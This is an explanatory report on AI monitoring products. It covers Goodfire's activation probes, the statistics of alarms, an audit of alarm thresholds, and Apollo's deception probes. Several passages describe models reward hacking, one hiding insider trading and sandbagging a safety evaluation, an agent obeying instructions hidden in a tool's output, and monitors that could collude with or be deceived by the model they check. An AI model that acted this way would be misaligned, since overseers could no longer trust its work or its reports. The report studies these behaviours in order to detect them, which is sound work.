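By April 2025 Goodfire was calling Ember a general-purpose platform and the Llama service an early demonstration of it. In February 2026 the company described a "model design environment" that it used with customers, partly to build monitors that run while a model is answering. That month it also marked the old SAE demo and API as deprecated. A customer who built a product on the Llama service at launch therefore had about fourteen months before needing a replacement.

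The current platform is Silico. According to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*, Silico includes an AI agent that takes a research goal, plans and runs experiments on the customer's model, and returns results the customer can inspect. It can use probes, SAEs and other methods. Silico is mainly a tool for investigating models, so a company that only wants a monitor may not need most of it.

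### Ready-made monitors for agents

On 8 October 2026, in partnership with Baseten and Hugging Face, Goodfire launched monitors that customers can switch on for models hosted by Baseten. The published figures are for Kimi K3, which most companies would find hard to run themselves. Baseten says it has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as the model for which Goodfire had to modify SGLang. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would take up 2.8 TB.

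Goodfire designed the monitors for agents, models that carry out a task in many steps, such as reading a file, writing a command and reacting to the result. Probes score the activations at each step. If a score is suspicious, a second model examines the case. The customer chooses the response, which can range from a log entry to a refusal to continue.

A monitor that checks every step can stop an agent before it runs a harmful command, but it also has more chances to raise a false alarm. If the probes wrongly flag one harmless step in a thousand, and these errors are independent, the monitor will flag 4.9% of harmless 50-step sessions and 18% of harmless 200-step sessions. Real errors tend to cluster in the same sessions, so the increase would probably be smaller. But a company whose agents work for hours should still expect more false alarms per session than a test on short sessions found.

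### Two versions of the launch figures

Press accounts of the launch attribute two different sets of results to Goodfire.

| | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious hacking sessions caught | 93% | 94% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.5% | 8.7% |
| Cost of Goodfire's monitor | About $185 per million exchanges | $51 for 1,500 sessions |
| Cost of monitors that read text | $5,420 or about $200,000 per million exchanges | $233 for 1,500 sessions |
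| Saving over the cheaper text monitor | About 29-fold | About 4.6-fold |

The first account also reports that running four probes adds a delay of less than 2%. A search did not find Goodfire's own announcement, which might explain the differences.

The two accounts probably describe different monitors or different tests, because their different units don't explain the gap in savings. In the second account, Goodfire's monitor costs 3.4 cents per session and the text monitor costs 15.5 cents. At the first account's prices for each monitor, those amounts would pay for about 184 exchanges and only 29 exchanges, and the sessions can't have had both lengths.

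The 29-fold saving may be for the probes alone, while the 4.6-fold saving includes the second model. The costs would fit if the second model cost as much to run as the text monitor and read about 18% of sessions. But the error rates don't fit, because a second model that rechecks suspicious sessions should reduce false alarms, and the account with the smaller saving has more of them.

A buyer should therefore ask Goodfire for the detection rate, false-positive rate and cost of a single configuration, all measured on the same sessions. The buyer should also ask whether the 2% delay includes the time a suspicious session spends waiting for the second model.

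The saving depends just as much on which monitor is used for comparison. If the bank from the previous section had 50,000 conversations a day with ten exchanges each, Goodfire's monitor would cost about $93 a day at the first account's price, while the two text monitors would cost $2,710 and $100,000. Goodfire's monitor would be more than a thousand times cheaper than the more expensive text monitor, but only a company that would otherwise have bought that one would save that much. How useful the alarms would be depends on how rare malicious sessions are in the bank's traffic.

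### The research on reward hacking

Three weeks before the launch, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presented probes for reward hacking, which means gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task, for example by finding the answer key or exploiting a bug in the program that checks the answers. This matters to any company that uses coding agents, because code written to satisfy a test may fail in use. Reward hacking is different from malicious hacking, so the launch figures don't show how well a monitor detects reward hacking.

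Goodfire tested Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, three of the most capable open-weight models, on three common agent benchmarks. It found reward hacking in 50–96% of test runs, depending on the model and benchmark.

These rates are so high partly because the behaviour Goodfire describes is broad. Its examples include copying a solution from memory when told to solve the problem, which is clearly cheating, but also recognising that a task is an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests. A programmer might think about hidden tests just to make sure the code handles unusual cases. A buyer should ask how many of the runs involved copying, tampering or another action that would have made the result useless.

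To find a signal, Goodfire took the difference between average activations on simple, artificial examples of code. It then searched for internet texts whose activations pointed most strongly in the resulting direction. One text described computer makers designing machines to do well on speed tests without being fast in ordinary use. Another described an image-processing model that hid information in its output for later use.

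This is a good check because neither text resembles the code examples, so the direction evidently captures something more general than a programming habit. But both texts are about cheating, and a model that reads them isn't cheating. The signal might therefore also appear when an agent reads a report about a rigged benchmark, or warns its user that a test would be easy to game. A buyer should try the monitor on harmless sessions like these before relying on it.

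According to Goodfire, its probes also catch cases that language models miss when they read the agent's written reasoning, and they generalize well beyond their training data. If true, this would strengthen the case for internal monitors, which so far rests mostly on cost. The evidence comes from a company that sells such monitors, but the three models are open-weight, so others can test the claim.

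The word "know" in the title is stronger than the evidence requires. In the text, Goodfire puts it in quotation marks and makes the more careful claim that an internal signal accompanies the behaviour. That is enough for a monitor, which only needs a signal that is reliably stronger when the model is cheating.

Goodfire suggests using the probes to pause training runs and to find broken or impossible tasks that encourage cheating. It has also used probes to train models directly. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes an experiment in which models solved maths puzzles and were told not to open a file of answers they had access to. Ordinary training taught them to open it almost every time, so Goodfire used a probe's signal to change what the training rewarded. Goodfire has tried this only on models about 1/300th the size of the largest models.

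This kind of training could affect a monitor that a customer buys later, because a model trained to keep a probe's score low might stop cheating, or it might learn to cheat in a way the probe doesn't detect. A buyer should ask whether anyone trained the model against the same probe, or a similar one, and how the monitor performed afterwards.

### Detecting personal data at Rakuten

The most detailed public account of a Goodfire monitor in use is about a simpler task. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, written by staff of both companies, describes a system that finds personal data in English and Japanese messages to Rakuten's AI agents, so that the data can be removed before any further processing. Rakuten wanted a monitor cheap enough to run on every message, and missing personal data was a more serious error than raising a false alarm.

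The monitor reads the activations of a "sidecar", a smaller model that processes the same messages in parallel, rather than those of the model that answers the user. The sidecar here is Llama 3.1 8B. The method would therefore work even if the main model were closed. The bank could use a sidecar to look for account numbers in text sent to or from a closed model, but it would learn nothing about that model's internal activity.

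Goodfire trained an SAE on the sidecar's activations at layer 12, using general English and Japanese web text. The SAE converted the 4,096 activations of each token into 32,768 features. Goodfire then trained a classifier on those features to label each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these. The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Goodfire chose it because it worked better with SAE features than the other classifiers they tried.

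Rakuten's privacy rules made the training data the hard part. To avoid training on real people's details, Goodfire used only messages invented by a language model. It tested the monitors on three sets of messages:

- invented messages like those in the training data
- a mixture that included invented messages made to look more like Rakuten's traffic
- real messages from Rakuten's users, which varied more in format and length and contained a different mix of personal data

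The third test makes this study valuable. Many published detection rates come from tests that resemble the training data, and in this study a different probe looked best when the test did not resemble it.

| Alternative | How it compared with the SAE probes |
|---|---|
| Probes on raw activations | Found less personal data, with a much larger drop on real messages |
| Attention probes | Held up better than the other raw-activation probes on real messages, but worse than the SAE probes |
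| DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned for the task | Equal on exact matches, better on partial matches |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted to find the data | F1 score of 51%, against 96% |
| GPT-5 Mini, prompted | Comparable accuracy at about 10 times the cost |
| Claude Opus 4.1, prompted | Comparable accuracy at about 500 times the cost |

An exact match means the monitor marked exactly the right tokens. For a partial match, it had to mark at least half of them as personal data, even if it chose the wrong kind. If an address is ten tokens long, marking five would count. A filter that deleted only those five might leave the street name or house number readable, so a company that wants to remove personal data should pay more attention to exact matches. Partial matches may be enough for a company that only wants to know which messages need attention.

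The 96% is harder to interpret. The text of the post doesn't specify whether the figure comes from the real messages or the invented ones. It is also an F1 score rather than a detection rate, so it doesn't show what share of the personal data the monitor missed, which was the most important number for Rakuten.

The result also doesn't mean that SAEs are generally better. It surprised Goodfire, because earlier studies had mostly found no advantage. Goodfire suggests that the SAE probes may have benefited from the unusually large difference between training and real data, the Japanese text, the labelling of individual tokens, and an SAE with fewer features than usual. On synthetic data in English only, the SAE probes did no better than probes on raw activations. They held up better in most tests where Goodfire deliberately mislabelled part of the training data.

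For a company choosing a monitor, the comparison with DeBERTa matters more. DeBERTa was considerably smaller than the sidecar but did as well or better at finding personal data in these tests. Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning a small model is sometimes better, but argues that a company using probes can add another one, for example for medical information, without retraining the first or running a second model. This makes the sidecar more attractive to a company that wants many detectors than to one that only wants to find personal data.

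The sidecar also limits the savings. Its probes need little compute, but an 8-billion-parameter model still has to process every message, which takes about 16 billion operations per token. The bank would avoid that extra computation only if its product already ran the model.

Goodfire describes Rakuten's deployment of the SAE probes as the first known use of SAEs in a company's safeguards for a language model. The deployment is good evidence that Goodfire can deliver a working monitor to a large customer, but much weaker evidence that the agent monitors on Baseten work. The personal-data probes read sections of at most 128 tokens and look for a few well-defined kinds of text, whereas a hacking session can run to many thousands of tokens, and each step may look harmless.

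### Other designs on the market

Many companies sell monitors that don't use activations. Apollo Research launched one called Watcher in February 2026. According to Inc. Russia, it checks each action a coding agent proposes before the agent carries it out, looking for risks such as leaked data or files deleted without permission. A fast general filter passes suspicious actions to a more specialised check, which can ask a person for approval or block the action. Watcher works with Claude Code and Codex, two coding agents built on closed models, because it only needs access to the agent's proposed actions.

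The argument for Goodfire's approach is that a model can disguise its internal activations less easily than its outward behaviour. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison objects to relying on AI monitors of any kind, since a model might notice that another model is watching and try to deceive it. He prefers detailed records of network activity. These would show an agent connecting to a forbidden server even if every probe score was low, so a company that buys an activation monitor for its agents should keep such records too.

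Guide Labs, which offers a product called Clarity, builds language models with human-readable concepts as part of their structure, whereas Goodfire attaches probes to models that others have built. Guide Labs' approach could make an alarm easier to explain, but a monitor that depends on such a structure can't simply be added to Kimi K3 or Llama. The bank should first ask whether Clarity works with its current model. If it doesn't, the bank would have to compare the quality of the two models' answers as well as the two monitors.

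### What the customer gets for its money

The clearest benefit of buying is that the seller does the engineering. Goodfire and Baseten handle the split layers, merged requests and cut-up prompts that make it difficult to save activations from a very large model. When Baseten changes its software, the customer doesn't have to find out why the probe scores have changed, provided the contract makes that the seller's job.

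Ready-made detectors also save the customer from collecting examples. Few companies have hundreds of recorded hacking sessions, and inventing realistic ones takes expertise. A specialist can do this work once for many customers. The advantage is smaller for a detector of something like the bank's account details, because the bank understands the problem better than the seller and would have to supply or check the examples anyway.

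Goodfire's *Master Services Agreement* doesn't require the company to provide any particular level of support, training or help with installation unless the order form specifies it. Someone at the bank would still have to decide how to respond to an alarm and read the flagged conversations.

### What the standard terms cover

Goodfire has separate standard terms for Silico and for its other hosted services. The versions current in May and June 2026 predate the Baseten monitors, so a buyer should first ask which terms apply and whether its contract is with Goodfire, Baseten or both. In both sets of terms, the order form overrides the standard text where the two conflict, so any special promises belong in the order form.

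Neither set of terms guarantees accuracy. Goodfire's *Silico Terms of Use* provide the platform "as is" and cap the company's total liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If the monitor caught 60% of hacking sessions instead of 93%, the customer would have no claim under the standard warranty. To have a claim, the customer would need an order form that promises a detection rate and specifies the test cases and threshold both sides would use to measure it.

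The customer would also have difficulty taking a monitor elsewhere. The Silico terms list probes among Goodfire's intellectual property, and a customer must delete or return all copies of that property when the agreement ends. Under the same terms, the customer owns the outputs and evaluation results from its work on the platform, which should include scores for individual conversations. It is less clear who owns a probe that the bank trained there on its own examples, so the bank should settle this before starting work.

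The Master Services Agreement bars Goodfire from using customer data to train general-purpose models, but the Silico terms give Goodfire a permanent licence to use data about the customer's work on the platform, including prompts and outputs, to train and improve the platform. Goodfire may not use this data in a way that identifies the customer or reveals confidential information, except as needed to run the service. A bank would probably want a stricter rule for data that includes its customers' messages.

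During a paid term, Goodfire may change its products but may not materially reduce the core functions that the customer bought. This gives the customer some protection against a sudden withdrawal, though the two sides may disagree about whether a particular detector is a core function. Products labelled pilot or beta have less protection, because Goodfire can discontinue them at any time. The Master Services Agreement also lets Goodfire suspend its service if one of its own suppliers cuts it off, which is a practical concern for a monitor that depends on another company's servers.

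A customer that wants to publish test results should settle whether the contract allows it before signing. The Silico terms allow use for the customer's internal business purposes and protect confidential information about Goodfire's products, whether or not Goodfire has marked it confidential. A bank that published the monitor's false-positive rate might be within its rights, but it would be safer with a sentence in the order form allowing publication.

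| Subject | What to ask for in writing |
|---|---|
| Test set | The number of bad and harmless sessions, where they came from, how long they were, and whether any resembled the training data |
| Labels | The written definition of a bad session, who applied it, and how often two people disagreed |
| Threshold | The value behind the published figures, the data used to choose it, and whether the customer can change it |
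| Stages | Separate results for the probes and for the probes with the second model, with the cost of each |
| Scores | A download of the score for every step and session, including those that raised no alarm |
| Publication | Permission to publish tests, including unfavourable ones, without the seller's approval |
| Changes | Notice before the seller alters a probe, the second model or the hosted model, and results from the same test set before and after |
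| Withdrawal | A minimum notice period, continued access during it, and either the probe weights or enough labelled data to train a replacement |

Sellers may refuse some of these requests for good reasons. Publishing the hacking sessions in a test set or giving out the probe weights could help attackers. If a seller refuses, the buyer can ask to see a sample of the sessions under a confidentiality agreement, or have the seller run the monitor on sessions the buyer has written and labelled.

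The best time to test the monitor is during a pilot, while the seller still wants the contract. Goodfire's *Pilot Agreement* doesn't include a commercial licence, so a customer needs a separate agreement to keep using the software after the evaluation period. The bank could prepare several hundred labelled conversations beforehand, including harmless ones that look suspicious, and keep them all out of any training. It should download the scores before the pilot ends, since it may lose access to the platform then.

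## Reading a published detection rate

To work out how many of a monitor's alarms will be real, an operator needs the base rate (the share of all sessions that are malicious) as well as the monitor's detection rate and false-positive rate.

One press account of Goodfire's launch reported that the company's agent monitor had a detection rate of 93% and a false-positive rate of 5.5%. Suppose an operator runs a monitor with these rates on one million sessions, and one in 1,000 is malicious. The monitor catches 930 of the 1,000 malicious sessions. It also flags 54,945 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only 930 of the 55,875 alarms are real, a precision of 1.7%. If staff spent five minutes on each alarm, they would need about 4,700 hours.

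| Malicious sessions | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 465,000 | 35,000 | 27,500 | 94% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,300 | 700 | 54,450 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 930 | 70 | 54,945 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 93 | 7 | 54,995 | 0.17% |

Many test sets, like the one in the first row, have about as many bad cases as harmless ones. A developer could truthfully publish a precision of 94% from such a test, even though the same monitor would have a precision of 1.7% on real traffic. The F1 score has the same problem because it includes precision, and here it would fall from 94% to 3%.

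With detection rate *d*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *p*, the formula is

precision = d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

A quicker method is to divide *d* by *f*. For this monitor the result is about 17, so an alarm multiplies the odds that a session is malicious by about 17. Odds of 1 to 999 become 17 to 999, which is still a small chance. The other press account of the launch gave rates of 94% and 8.7%, for which the factor is only 11. At a base rate of one in 1,000, a monitor with those rates would catch ten more malicious sessions per million sessions than the 93% monitor, but raise about 32,000 more false alarms. The 93% monitor would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09% for half of its alarms to be real at that base rate.

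Operators rarely know the base rate, and they can't infer it from the number of alarms. The monitor would raise about 55,900 alarms if one session in 1,000 were malicious and about 55,100 if one in 10,000 were. A slightly different false-positive rate would produce the same difference. The operator has to read a random sample of the alarms and count how many are real.

### When a second model reviews the alarms

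Low precision matters less if a language model reviews the alarms before people do. Suppose this reviewer keeps 95% of the real alarms and clears 98% of the false ones. Of the 55,875 alarms, about 884 real and 1,099 false ones remain, so the precision rises to 45%. The probe and reviewer together have a detection rate of 88% and a false-positive rate of 0.11%. The detection rate is lower than the probe's alone because the reviewer clears some real alarms.

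If the published 93% detection rate and 5.5% false-positive rate describe the probe alone, staff might get about 2,000 alarms, but they would get nearly 56,000 if the rates describe the whole cascade. A reader should also check that both rates describe the same stage. Pairing the probe's detection rate with the cascade's false-positive rate would give "93% and 0.11%", which is better than the system achieves at any stage.

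The reviewer's own rates have to be measured on cases the probe flagged. Harmless sessions that a probe flags, such as those in which an engineer tests the security of the company's own server, tend to look suspicious, and a reviewer may find them harder to clear than ordinary traffic. If the reviewer cleared only 80% of them, almost 11,000 false alarms would remain and the precision would be 7%.

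Someone has to check unflagged traffic to find out what a first stage misses. OpenAI does this in its internal system for detecting misaligned behaviour, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report. OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as many cases as possible, and also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag, because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

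In the example above, a 5% sample would contain about 47,200 sessions and nearly double the reviewer's work. On average, it would include three or four of the 70 missed sessions. If the reviewer found four, the operator would estimate 80 misses in total, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 200. A random sample like this can reveal a serious blind spot but gives only a rough estimate of the size of a small one.

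### How much a percentage can vary by chance

If a monitor catches 93 of 100 malicious test sessions, its true detection rate could easily be several points higher or lower. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate this uncertainty. For an observed rate *p* from *n* cases, it runs between the two values of

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If many developers ran tests like this one, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

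| Result | Cases in the test | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 93% of malicious sessions caught | 100 | 86–97% |
| 93% of malicious sessions caught | 750 | 91–95% |
| 5.5% of harmless sessions flagged | 200 | 3.1–9.6% |
| 5.5% of harmless sessions flagged | 2,000 | 4.6–6.6% |

Uncertainty in the false-positive rate often matters more to an operator than uncertainty in the detection rate. A test on 200 harmless sessions can leave the rate so uncertain that a million harmless sessions in use could produce anywhere from 31,000 to 96,000 false alarms. Detection rates of 93% and 94%, each measured on 100 cases, are too close to justify preferring either monitor.

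The calculation assumes independent cases. If a developer wrote ten attacks and made ten slightly different versions of each, the test has 100 malicious sessions but may provide little more information than ten sessions would. The interval also doesn't account for any differences between real attacks and the test attacks, which can cause a much larger error.

### What counts as one case

A false-positive rate might be the share of harmless tokens, exchanges or whole sessions that a monitor flags. If errors are independent, a rate of *p* per exchange becomes 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for sessions of *n* exchanges, which is how the earlier figures for agent sessions of 50 and 200 steps were calculated. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applies this formula to a rate of 5% per opportunity, which becomes 22.6% after five opportunities, 40.1% after ten and 64.2% after twenty.

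The result is only a guide, because real errors tend to cluster. If a monitor makes all its errors in the same few sessions, the session rate can be as low as the exchange rate. If it never makes two in the same session, the session rate can be as high as *n* times *p*. A false-positive rate of 5.5% per exchange could therefore mean false positives in 5.5% to 55% of ten-exchange sessions. If the errors were independent, the figure would be 43%. A reader can't narrow this range using the published rate alone.

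The effect is stronger for monitors that label individual tokens, as Rakuten's does. If a personal-data filter wrongly marked one harmless token in 1,000, and its errors were independent, 63% of harmless 1,000-token messages would contain at least one wrongly marked token.

A detection rate also depends on whether it is counted per exchange or per session. A hacking session may contain thirty suspicious exchanges, and a monitor that flags any one of them is counted as catching the session. The rate per session will then be higher than the rate per exchange, though the alarm may come after the damage. The right unit is usually whatever the staff will review or the system will block.

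### An audit of four alarm policies

Gao, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, tested whether monitors with a high AUROC also work as alarms. The audit covers four tasks:

- recognising high-stakes conversations, using McKenzie and colleagues' data
- predicting, before the answer begins, whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse a request
- predicting whether an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B will obey a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output, using the AgentDojo benchmark
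- predicting whether a web agent will fail at a task in SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records

For each task, Gao compared a monitor that used only visible information, mainly the text, against a probe on activations and against a combination of the two. In every task except the first, the visible-information monitor also used predictions from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Gao then set thresholds for false-alarm budgets of 5% and 10%, using harmless cases kept out of training. Gao wanted to be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate would stay within the budget, which takes at least 59 cases for the 5% budget and 29 for the 10% budget. The minimum of 59 applies when the threshold is the highest score among *m* harmless cases. If more than 5% of all harmless cases scored above that threshold, the chance that none of the *m* did would be less than 0.95ᵐ, which first falls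 below 5% when *m* is 59. With fewer cases than the minimum, Gao's procedure sets no threshold and the monitor raises no alarms.

| Task | Monitor | AUROC | Caught / falsely flagged, 5% budget | Caught / falsely flagged, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | Visible information | 0.940 | 38% / 0.3% | 67% / 5.0% |
| | Combined | 0.957 | 64% / 0.7% | 74% / 2.3% |
| Refusals | Visible information | 0.899 | 61% / 4.7% | 74% / 11.8% |
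| | Combined | 0.935 | 72% / 2.4% | 78% / 9.1% |
| Hidden instructions | Visible information | 0.786 | 5% / 2.7% | 58% / 20.0% |
| | Combined | 0.799 | 3% / 0% | 58% / 20.0% |
| Web-agent failures | Visible information | 0.850 | No threshold | No threshold |
| | Combined | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

The web-agent task had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting a threshold. A careless developer could have reported the resulting lack of alarms as a false-positive rate of zero.

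The hidden-instruction task produced the widest gap between AUROC and usefulness. A probe on averaged activations had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual runs, yet at the 5% false-alarm budget it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instruction. This is partly because false alarms were counted per case rather than per run. Gao ran every case ten times and counted a false alarm if the monitor flagged any of the harmless runs, which is the relevant measure for a system that retries its tasks. One high-scoring harmless run in ten is then enough to raise the threshold. When Gao counted only the first run of each case, the share of harmful cases caught by the visible-information monitor at the same budget rose from 5% to 36%, though only 14 harmful cases remained.

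The thresholds also transferred badly to new tasks. The main activation probe, which read the last token before the agent's next step, flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases (18.7%) at the 10% budget. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a result this bad would have occurred about 0.2% of the time. The two sets used different user tasks, so a company will probably need to reset its threshold when it gives an agent new work.

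The overall rate also did not show differences between applications. At the 5% budget, both of the visible-information monitor's false alarms came from tasks in the workplace chat program Slack. It flagged 14% of the harmless Slack cases, compared with 2.7% of harmless cases overall.

In the refusal task, Gao also trained a probe specifically for low false-positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a 10% false-positive budget it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A buyer who chose by AUROC would have picked the worse probe at that budget. This is only an example of what can happen, because Gao had already seen the test results. A similar attempt for the 5% budget also made detection much worse.

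None of the monitors met Gao's standard for a valid alarm, which included catching 80% of bad cases at both budgets. Gao chose the 80% figure, and some monitors that failed could still be useful. The combined high-stakes monitor caught 64% of bad cases while flagging 0.7% of harmless conversations. An alarm from it therefore multiplied the odds of a bad case by about 97, compared with 17 for the rates at the start of this section. But the published rates imply only two false alarms among about 300 harmless conversations, so the 95% interval for the false-positive rate is wide, from 0.2% to 2.4%.

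The audit can't show how often activation monitors fail in general, because Gao didn't choose the four tasks at random. Gao also designed the analyses of high-stakes conversations and refusals after seeing earlier results on the same benchmarks. In the official refusal test, 207 of the 969 requests also appeared in the training data, although removing them changed little. Both agent tests used one layer of one small model. The hidden-instruction test used one kind of attack and had only 38 of the 40 harmful cases Gao had required in advance. Gao didn't measure the burden of reviewing alarms or blocking actions. The results are strong evidence that AUROC alone can mislead a buyer, but they reveal little about any particular product.

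### Why a detector needs a comparison

An AUROC of 0.957 for high-stakes conversations is weak evidence on its own for reading activations, because a simple classifier of the words reached 0.940. Activations helped more clearly at the 5% budget, where the combined monitor caught 26 percentage points more, with a 95% interval from 15 to 43. For hidden instructions at the 10% budget, the monitors with and without activations made the same decision on every harmful case. A buyer who saw only the combined monitor's results couldn't tell whether activations had improved detection.

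As Gao points out, activations can't contain information that is absent from everything the model has read. A probe can still outperform a practical text monitor because the model has already extracted that information. Whether it does depends on the property being detected, the text monitor and how much computation each may use.

For factual errors, the comparison may not need a second model. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters on 500 trivia questions. They compared how well wrong answers could be detected by linear probes and by the model's own confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to the tokens of its answer.

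| Model | Parameters | Probe AUROC | Confidence AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Confidence did better than the probe for every model with at least 410 million parameters, even though the probe's figure is the best of five token positions. The paper's abstract gives the largest gap as 0.157, but the largest in the individual results is 0.101, for Pythia-6.9B, so it is safer to rely on the individual results.

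Roy and colleagues think probes still have one advantage over confidence, because they can flag a question before the model starts to answer. Confidence isn't available until the model has produced some of the answer. But the early signal was weak, with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.66 for the four models above one billion parameters. The models are small by current standards and the questions have short answers, so the result may not hold for a large model writing a legal summary. Even so, anyone selling a probe for factual errors should show that it beats confidence.

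Confidence would be a poor baseline for misuse, since a model can be entirely confident while writing malicious code. The natural comparison is a monitor that reads the text. McKenzie and colleagues' probes beat several language models on average AUROC, and even where a language model was the better monitor on its own, adding a probe usually gave the same performance for a half to a third of the compute. Oldfield and colleagues also report preliminary results in which probes beat larger language-model monitors, and smaller models built for moderation, at recognising harmful prompts, though their probes had the advantage of a large training set from the same collection as the test prompts.

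Comparisons between monitors often give one an advantage that is easy to overlook. For example, a probe trained for a task may beat a language model that received one hastily written prompt. A fair comparison gives both monitors the same labelled examples, sets their thresholds to give the same false-positive rate, and tests both on data that neither has seen.

Cost comparisons need the same care. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) compares monitors by how much they detect at a fixed budget and how much they cost per trace, the complete record of a session. A text monitor's cost depends mainly on the tokens it reads and writes, and prices per token vary about tenfold between classes of model. Rereading increases the token count. In a session of 50 messages with 200 tokens each, a monitor processes 10,000 tokens if it reads each message once, but 255,000 if it rereads the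 whole history after each message. Choices like these could explain much of the 37-fold difference between the two text monitors in the first account of Goodfire's prices.

Some differences between monitors won't appear in ordinary tests. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* raises the possibility that a monitoring question could prompt a model to collude with the model it is checking. A plain probe doesn't use a question, so it can't trigger this. The concern is speculative, but a test in which every model cooperates with monitoring would give no evidence either way.

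### What a claim must include

The following invented claim is detailed enough for someone else to check, if they can access the monitor and suitable test cases.

| Item | Example | What a reader can't judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The public weights of a named model, released in March, with no compression | Whether the result applies to the model now in use |
| Population | Coding-agent sessions of 20–60 exchanges; hired testers wrote the malicious ones and consenting customers supplied the harmless ones | Whether the test resembles the reader's traffic |
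| Labels | Two security engineers applied a published definition and agreed on 94% of sessions | What the monitor actually detects |
| Sample sizes | 698 of 750 malicious sessions caught; 110 of 2,000 harmless sessions flagged | How far chance could have changed the rates |
| Threshold | 0.71, set for a 5% false-positive rate on 1,500 other harmless sessions | Whether the developer tuned the monitor to the test |
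| Unit | A session counts as flagged if any exchange scores above the threshold; the rates describe the probe, before any second stage | How many alarms the staff would receive |
| Baseline | A named language model with a published prompt caught 701 of the same 750 sessions and flagged 120 of the same 2,000 | Whether reading activations was worth the trouble |

The counts are more useful than the percentages because a reader can use them to calculate the intervals and then estimate the precision for any base rate. In this example, the language model's rates are so close to the probe's that the main reason to choose the probe would be its lower cost.

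Gao's list of eight requirements includes cost and when the monitor reads its score. That timing determines whether an alarm can prevent harm or only help explain it. Gao also asks developers not to split versions of the same request between the training and test data. A developer can report all of this on one page without releasing the monitor or revealing any customer conversations.

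## Repeating a claim from released materials

Apollo Research published the code, test cases and scores for its deception probes on Llama 3.3 70B, so outsiders can check its claims in detail. Several people have since tried to repeat or extend the results. Between them, they confirmed Apollo's AUROCs, found an apparent error behind its detection rate, and identified kinds of deception that similar probes miss.

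### Apollo's deception probes

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, wanted to detect when a model misleads people on purpose, even if its answer looks harmless. They trained linear probes on two kinds of simple data:

- Instruction pairs. An instruction tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person, and the same statement of fact follows in both cases. The training leaves out the end of the statement. Because the remaining words are identical, the probe has to learn the effect of the instruction.
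- Short roleplays. A character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone, and the label records whether the model's reply was deceptive.

The probes were then tested in three more realistic settings. Llama conceals insider trading in the first, deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging) in the second, and takes part in longer roleplays in the third. Llama wrote all the replies itself.

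| Test set | Honest dialogues | Deceptive dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading | 80 | 91 |
| Sandbagging | 512 | 420 |
| Roleplay | 84 | 203 |

The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999 on the test sets. With the threshold set to flag 1% of chat replies unrelated to deception, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive replies.

The 1% false-positive rate therefore applies to easy cases. An honest reply from a model that has just been tempted to hide insider trading is harder to recognize as honest than a reply about recipes, and the test sets are too small to measure a rate as low as 1%. Even if the probe flagged none of the 80 honest insider-trading dialogues, the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate on them would extend to 4.6%.

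Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues called their probes promising for future monitoring but not good enough to be a robust defence. In a forum post about the work, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, they noted that the probe responded much less to unrelated chat, so it might partly detect text about deception instead of deceptive text. Some false alarms on honest replies had no easy explanation. GPT-4o did about as well as the probe just by reading the transcript and judging whether Llama had been deceptive, even though the researchers had spent more effort improving the probe.

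Readers of the post disagreed about how good the results were. One argued that many people had hoped interpretability would provide information missing from the model's written reasoning, and that probes that struggle to beat GPT-4o aren't providing it. The same reader later conceded that a probe might find such information and still do no better overall because of other weaknesses. Another reader called the results a great start and summarised them as an accuracy of 96–99%, but an AUROC of 0.96 doesn't mean that 96% of the verdicts are right.

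Apollo's released materials include:

- the code
- a website with the probe's outputs, including its scores on the model's written reasoning
- the replies from the three test sets, with their labels
- the scores behind the published AUROCs
- a trained probe for the 70B model

Meta supplies the weights of the model itself.

### Recomputing the published figures

An August 2026 post on LessWrong used the released scores to recompute nine AUROCs that Apollo had published, and got exactly the same values. This confirms Apollo's arithmetic, but not that the labels are correct or that the probe would work on other data.

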